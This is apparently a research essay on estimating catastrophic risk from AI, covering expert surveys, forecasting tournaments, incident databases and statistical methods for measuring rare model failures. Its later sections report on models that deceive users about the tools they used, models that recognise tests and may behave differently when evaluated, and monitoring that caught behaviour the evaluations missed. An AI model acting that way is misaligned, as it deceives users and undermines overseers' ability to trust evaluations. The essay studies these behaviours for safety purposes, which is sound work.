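Steinhardt looks for features that past catastrophes had in common instead of choosing a single comparison. AI has several of them, including the ability to copy itself, adapt and coordinate, and it could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. Steinhardt acknowledges that AI might help prevent famines or limit climate change. Many technologies have had such benefits, but almost none could copy itself, adapt and act in groups. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10% to the historical 5% chance that some event will kill at least 10% of humanity within 25 years.

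The 5% comes from counting past events, but the 10% is a personal judgement. A list of features found in catastrophes cannot give a probability, because we also need to know how often those features were present without a catastrophe following. Steinhardt's strict list includes two of Clauset's 95 wars and at most one of the 395 epidemics that Marani and colleagues collected. Roughly, then, a war had about a 2% chance of killing 1% of humanity within a decade, and an epidemic had at most about a 0.3% chance.

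Estimates based on past epidemics and wars give the chance of catastrophe per epidemic or per war. To apply them to AI, an analyst would have to decide what corresponds to one epidemic, perhaps a new model or an escape from human control, and how often it will happen. Epidemics and wars also each have only some of AI's features, since a virus can't plan and an army can't copy itself. The spread of humans is the closest past case that combines most of these features, so an analyst who requires all of them is left with a reference class of one extreme case.

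Shared features are a better guide to what researchers should investigate, such as whether AI systems could copy themselves without permission or operate without human help. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to extinction into steps. An AI system or its user does something harmful, the damage spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to adapt or recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. Even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and in different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction.

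### The case against using any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by using past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

They accept that there is never a single correct reference class, even for car insurance. But insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, whereas no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. They think animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate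 how often larger ones happen and how much damage they would do. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance.

Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

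Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They conclude that no one could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

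This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on comparing total scores, which very unlikely events hardly affect. Checking directly whether events happen as often as predicted takes far fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that those forecasts were too high. More seriously, skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to AI.

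Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggerated risk estimates. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose higher numbers. They add that governments must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, and so place the burden of proof on those who use high estimates to argue for such limits.

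In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

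### Deciding without agreeing on the risk

That answer is a judgement about the risk, even though it contains no number. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay describes restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader made a similar point in the comments, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The burden of proof concerns who should have to justify a policy, so it is not evidence that the risk is low.

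A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus also replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning and other qualitative methods.

Others reject the comparison with normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that human control will keep it safe even if its aims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the job market in 2035, but objects that they describe only what they consider the median outcome. Even if the median outcome includes no catastrophe, the probability of one could be anything below 50%.

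Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction, and its downsides are as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. The median estimates of experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were both higher than that, so the two groups could support the precaution without agreeing on the risk. If the downsides were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 2%, and the groups would disagree about the precaution too.

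Someone who reports a range of risks still has to weigh the possibilities within it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, but prefers to present a range because averages can mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 30%. The overall risk is then 3.1%, which is the relevant figure for a decision that can't wait. The range is useful for deciding what to study, since finding out which value is right would change the estimate so much.

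### Scenarios for underwriters

All these comparisons assume that analysts know what kind of disaster to look for. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about disasters that nobody has imagined. They propose combining scenario writing with the methods of insurance underwriters, who estimate the chance and size of a loss.

Their starting point is a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over t years is

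X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the number of disasters, which follows a Poisson process, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. An insurer can't estimate the distribution of Z without some idea of what could go wrong. The proposed procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster involving AI.
2. Underwriters estimate the probability of the disaster over a given period, and the losses if it happens.
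3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

This approach is modelled on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate the losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the spread of radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Carpenter and colleagues outline an equivalent scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to develop a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers to it on the New York subway.

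The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because it did not address how likely the bombing was. Insurers know what buildings and medical treatment cost, but they have no similar data on terrorists who use AI. The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, though perhaps better ones, because a detailed story shows what would have to happen and where someone could intervene. Carpenter and colleagues expect such detail to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. They also want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should prevent whoever writes a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is.

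Adding up the results would overestimate the total risk if several stories described overlapping events, and underestimate it if the writers missed an important danger. Any one detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written. And 5,000 people is a tiny fraction of 1% of humanity, which is 80 million, so estimating the risk of a catastrophe would require either far more extreme stories or another long extrapolation.

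### How far the estimates differ

The best-known estimates of AI risk come from prominent individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than extinction.

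Surveys include more people, but their questions also cover different outcomes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

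The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a panel the institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

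| Group and year | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
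| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

The 2026 panel's median estimates for the period to 2050 were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Steinhardt's estimate of an extra 10% from AI is twice the panel's higher figure, for a similar period and the same death toll.

An overall estimate would require knowing how likely rapid progress is. The panel's earlier figure of 23% can't be used directly, because the question involved predicting how the panel itself would later judge progress (see the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

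Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill 10% of humanity by 2100. Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.002 a year implies almost the same figure, 14%, without any contribution from AI. The experts therefore seem to think that other catastrophes have become much less likely, and that AI could make up most of the difference.

Some estimates also change easily. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event about a book, co-written by Soares, arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question assumed that AI companies would face little outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered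 their estimates, and none raised them.

### How much depends on the comparison?

The choice of comparison could account for the whole gap between the experts' and superforecasters' 2022 extinction estimates. Freitas-Groff's averages are 6.7% for displaced species and 0.005% for known extinction risks. Someone who accepts both averages and gives the displaced species 45% of the weight gets 3%, the experts' median. Reducing that weight to 6% gives about 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median.

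This calculation does not show that the forecasters reasoned this way. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written explanations speculated about how AI might behave and contained no quantitative models. They also cite a smaller follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Its 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The concerned group's figure is about three times the average for displaced species, so defending it requires the more extreme animal cases or arguments about AI itself.

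Different expectations about the speed of AI progress no longer seem to explain much of the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

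Experts and superforecasters also largely agree about how likely smaller disasters are. In the May–June survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If superforecasters still give much lower estimates for extinction, the main disagreement must be about how likely a serious accident or attack is to grow into something far worse.

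### How the forecasts have fared

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
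|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results probably share a cause, since faster progress in general would raise all four scores. Treating them as a single surprise gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. If the results were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

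*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of its experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies expected when they warned that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

People who worry about AI do not always overestimate its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

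If superforecasters assumed that AI would advance slowly, faster progress is a reason for them to raise their estimates of the risk. The increase might be fivefold, judging by the 2026 experts, whose estimate for 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. That would raise the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%.

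The tournament gives little reason to trust one group's risk estimates over the other's. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Neither group's typical member did better than a simple forecast of no change. Participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

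## What can AI incidents and tests so far show about a far worse event?

Comparisons with other disasters give widely different estimates of the risk from AI, and so do experts. AI's own record is another possible source of evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people soon began using such systems. In the four years since, AI has not caused a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. But it has contributed to many smaller harms, and researchers have tested AI models extensively for dangerous behaviour.

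### Four years without a catastrophe

After four years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year (3/4), which would mean a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance for next year, and Sevilla and Erdil's continuous version gives 20%.

These estimates mostly reflect the priors. In the last two rows of the table, the prior has the same weight as 100 or 1,000 years of experience, so four more years hardly change the estimate.

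| Starting opinion | Chance of a catastrophe in a year, before the record | Chance for next year, after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's prior | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Haldane's rule: half on "never", half spread as in Laplace | 1 in 4 | 1 in 36 |
| Like one event in 100 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 104 |
| Like one event in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,004 |

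The record is only about 4% more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in 100. It is only 1.5 times as likely at 1 in 1,000 as it is even at 1 in 10.

Counting from an earlier year lowers the estimate without adding much relevant evidence. The workshop that established AI as a field took place in 1956, and 70 years without a catastrophe would reduce Laplace's estimate to 1.4%. But for most of that time, AI programs could do little more than play board games or solve narrow technical problems.

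### Counting conversations instead of years

People have used AI an enormous number of times in only four years. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. Suppose the total so far is a trillion conversations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of three catastrophes per trillion conversations, which sounds far more reassuring than 0.75 a year.

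The reassurance disappears when we apply the bound to future use. Over the next trillion conversations, a rate of three per trillion would produce three catastrophes on average. In general, the bound is

expected future events ≤ 3 × (future exposure ÷ past exposure).

If AI is used as much again as it has been so far, the upper bound is always three expected events, whether we count use in years, conversations or words, because the unit cancels. Sevilla and Erdil's formula likewise always gives a one in two chance of at least one event.

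If use is growing, counting conversations instead of years raises the estimates. Suppose the number of conversations doubles every year. Taking the first year's conversations as one unit, the four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and next year alone will contain 16. The upper bound for next year is then 3.2 expected catastrophes instead of 0.75, and Sevilla and Erdil's estimate rises from 20% to 52%. The estimates rise because the past record covers less exposure than the coming year will, and growth alone doesn't show that AI is this dangerous.

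Most conversations are also poor trials of the danger. A request for a recipe, for example, could hardly lead to a catastrophe. A better unit might be the hours that AI agents, which can act on their own, spend controlling important equipment, or the number of times terrorists have sought a model's help. Both are much harder to count. Conversations are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

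Developers also replace their models every few months. A trillion safe conversations with old models are good evidence about a new model only if the new one is similar in the relevant ways. If it is the first that could help someone make a biological weapon, the earlier conversations provide almost no evidence about that risk.

### What the incident databases contain

Smaller harms from AI are common enough that several databases record them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes two of the main ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which draw mostly on news and trade media. Members of the public can also submit cases, and editors review them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a third, from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), which groups news reports instead.

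The number of recorded AI incidents depends heavily on how they are counted. By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618. In September, the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. *RiskNet* (2026), a research dataset, sorted 265,000 news reports into groups averaging 4.87 reports, which implies roughly 54,000 incidents.

Few recorded AI incidents resemble an early stage of a catastrophe. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. They include 27 scams and impersonations, 25 political influence operations and 19 errors in legal and other formal documents. In one scam, a fake image of a missing puppy was used to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida. Some cases are much more serious, such as the reported role of an AI targeting system in a deadly American strike on an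 Iranian primary school.

At least 15 of the 148 cases concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of fake videos around an election there and searched local news for earlier cases. Another entry, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, was added five years later. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the increase from 109 new cases in the previous roundup to 148 in this one.

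### Is AI causing more harm, or are more people reporting it?

Yearly counts of reported AI incidents have risen steeply. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures on the website Globaia. TIME reporter Booth (2026) puts the growth from 2022 to 2024 at 50% a year. These totals can still change because editors keep adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Meanwhile, the OECD finds that incidents have become a smaller share of all news about AI.

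The number of reported AI incidents roughly equals the amount of AI use, times the rate of harm per use, times the chance that a harmful event reaches the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the count alone reflects events involving self-driving cars, which have better records. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days, and to report how far the cars have driven.

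From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, so one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.20. Some mismatch is unsurprising because journalists tend to ignore minor collisions and the database also covers places outside California. But the database's monthly count follows collisions too weakly to be a good guide to whether self-driving cars are becoming safer.

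The mileage figures add information the database lacks. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles seemed to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Most other uses of AI have no equivalent of mileage. To study deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects. After adjusting for this estimate and for media attention, they found the main increase in March 2022, a year before the surge in the raw count.

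### How severe are the incidents?

Extrapolating from small harms to a catastrophe would require knowing how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. Researchers do not yet seem to have estimated this for AI, at least not with harm measured in deaths or money lost.

The closest attempt, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), analysed 1,498 incidents that a team at MIT had rated for severity from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5. The ratings put incidents in order, but they can't be used to fit a power law because the step from 4 to 5 could represent ten times the damage or a thousand times. Language models classify the incidents because there are too many for people to review carefully, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*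 (2026).

*RiskNet* fits a power law to the number of news reports about each incident. That number measures attention rather than harm, and a chatbot's offensive joke may get more coverage than a fatal medical error.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses are growing. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed but does not claim they already are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its assumed losses from AI agents against cyberattacks and software failures, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. The comparison makes the assumed losses plausible, but the paper does not estimate how often AI agents will cause them.

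Even a well-fitted curve would have to be extended far beyond the data. If the deadliest AI incident so far had killed 200 people, a catastrophe would be 400,000 times as deadly. With a tail exponent of 1.4, as for terrorist attacks, about one in 70 million incidents that killed at least 200 people would be a catastrophe. With an exponent of 0.7, closer to the estimates for epidemics, it would be about one in 8,000. Nobody knows which exponent is closer to the right one for AI, or whether a single curve could cover both car crashes and engineered pandemics.

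### Measuring rare behaviour directly

Researchers can run an AI model as often as they can afford, which nobody can do with a war. The simplest test is to give the model many inputs and count its failures. If a model fails three times in 100,000 conversations on average, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one failure, as OpenAI notes in a study of public chat data. This is the rule of three again. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take three billion conversations without a failure, so simple counting is too slow for very rare failures.

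Jones and colleagues get more information from each test. A model's replies are partly random, so a question that usually gets a safe reply may occasionally get a dangerous one. Their method estimates that chance for each question and extrapolates from the worst:

1. Take a sample of up to 1,000 questions. For each, estimate the chance p of an unwanted reply, either by asking repeatedly or by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
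2. Convert each chance into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a nearly straight line among the highest scores.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst question in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst question in 100 gets a dangerous reply one time in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 gets a dangerous reply one time in 1,000. If the trend continued in a straight line, the worst in 100,000 would get a dangerous reply about 2% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions with one reply each would probably have found no dangerous replies.

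The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 questions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about fifty, so some misses must have been very large. A log-normal curve fitted to all the questions did worse and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

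These tests extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand. A billion questions is less than a day's use, and going from 1,000 questions to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend that far, but they have not checked it. They also assume that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, whereas someone trying to misuse a model will change their questions until one works.

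### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure with a probability of one in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within about 10% would take about ten million samples by simple counting, but only about 100,000 with subset simulation.

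The method begins with 20,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth that come closest to causing a failure. It then generates 20,000 new inputs that are at least as close, keeps the best tenth of those, and continues in the same way. After five stages the probability is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000,

and the total number of samples is 5 × 20,000. This doesn't repeat General Electric's mistake of assuming that failures are independent, because each one-in-ten chance applies only to inputs that have already passed the earlier stages.

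It is hard to decide which inputs are closest to failure. Engineers testing a bridge can measure how near it is to its maximum load, but conversations have no obvious equivalent. Wang and colleagues use examples of safe and unsafe conversations to find a measure in a language model's internal activity. On attempts to get around a model's safety rules, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. A measure based on known failures could still miss a completely different kind of failure.

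A third method changes the model so that it fails more often, then corrects for the change. If a particular failure has a one in a billion chance in the original model and a one in 100 chance in the altered model, each occurrence in the altered model counts as one ten-millionth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events on the smaller of its two models, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about sixteen.

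Those models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Many of the events were simple, such as a particular word appearing, so that the team could check the answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies an even smaller model that writes children's stories, and describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

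### How well have forecasts matched real use?

All of these studies checked their estimates against other tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, instead compared forecasts with how models behaved after release. The team took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the tools it had used. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but worked retrospectively for earlier models.

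OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The team forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

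Overall, the simulation did about as well as a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate than that forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for eight. This is encouraging, since large changes are what a developer most needs to know about before releasing a model.

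The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, misbehaviour just rarer than that would still happen almost 5,000 times a day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Such simulations are therefore most informative about common misbehaviour, but a single very rare failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

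### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide to real use if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model's written reasoning referred to being tested 27% of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.02% in real use.

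A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But if it does behave differently, running more of the same tests would only estimate its behaviour under test more precisely. Basing tests on real conversations reduces this problem, at least for ordinary chat. Basing tests on real work is harder for agents, because they depend on files and websites that keep changing. The most worrying kinds of misbehaviour are also difficult to detect without reading the model's reasoning, and future models may reason in ways that people can't follow.

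Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only over a long period of work. In a 2026 statement reproduced on the blog thezvi, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring a model's use inside the company had revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed.

### From a dangerous reply to a catastrophe

Even a perfect measurement of a model's behaviour would leave most of the risk unknown. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a day and gives a seriously dangerous reply once in ten million. It would give about 36,500 dangerous replies a year. The annual risk of catastrophe would be about 1 in 27,000 if each of those replies had a one in a billion chance of leading to one, but 3.6% if the chance were one in a million. No test of the model alone can show which chance is closer to the truth, because that depends on who receives the reply, what else they need, and whether anyone stops them.

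AI risk modelling is meant to estimate those later steps. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what the field still lacks. Incident reports often don't show what the AI contributed to an attack and what the attacker could have done without it. This will become harder to determine as AI becomes a normal part of people's work, because few attacks without AI will be left for comparison.

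Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. Jackson and colleagues doubt this, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Allowing for such links requires far more information, since five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders change their methods, sometimes within hours. A bank might block an AI-assisted attack after the first theft, and the attackers might then use AI to get around the new defence.

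The workshop participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because each model covers only a few of the ways a disaster could happen. That is true only if the estimates for those few are not too high, which nobody can yet check. Flood models can be compared with past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes, and records of near misses are poor. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several different models and looking for conclusions that the models share, such as which safeguard would help most. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the models relied on the same experts or incident reports.

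Researchers can still test individual parts of a risk model. For example, they can measure how much an AI system helps novices carry out part of a cyberattack. If a model assumes that AI doubles novices' chance of success and the experiment finds no improvement, the model's risk estimate should fall. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every such assumption and revisiting it whenever a much more capable AI system appears, since an experiment on last year's system may no longer apply. Experiments of this kind cannot measure how the police, hospitals and governments would respond to a real attack.
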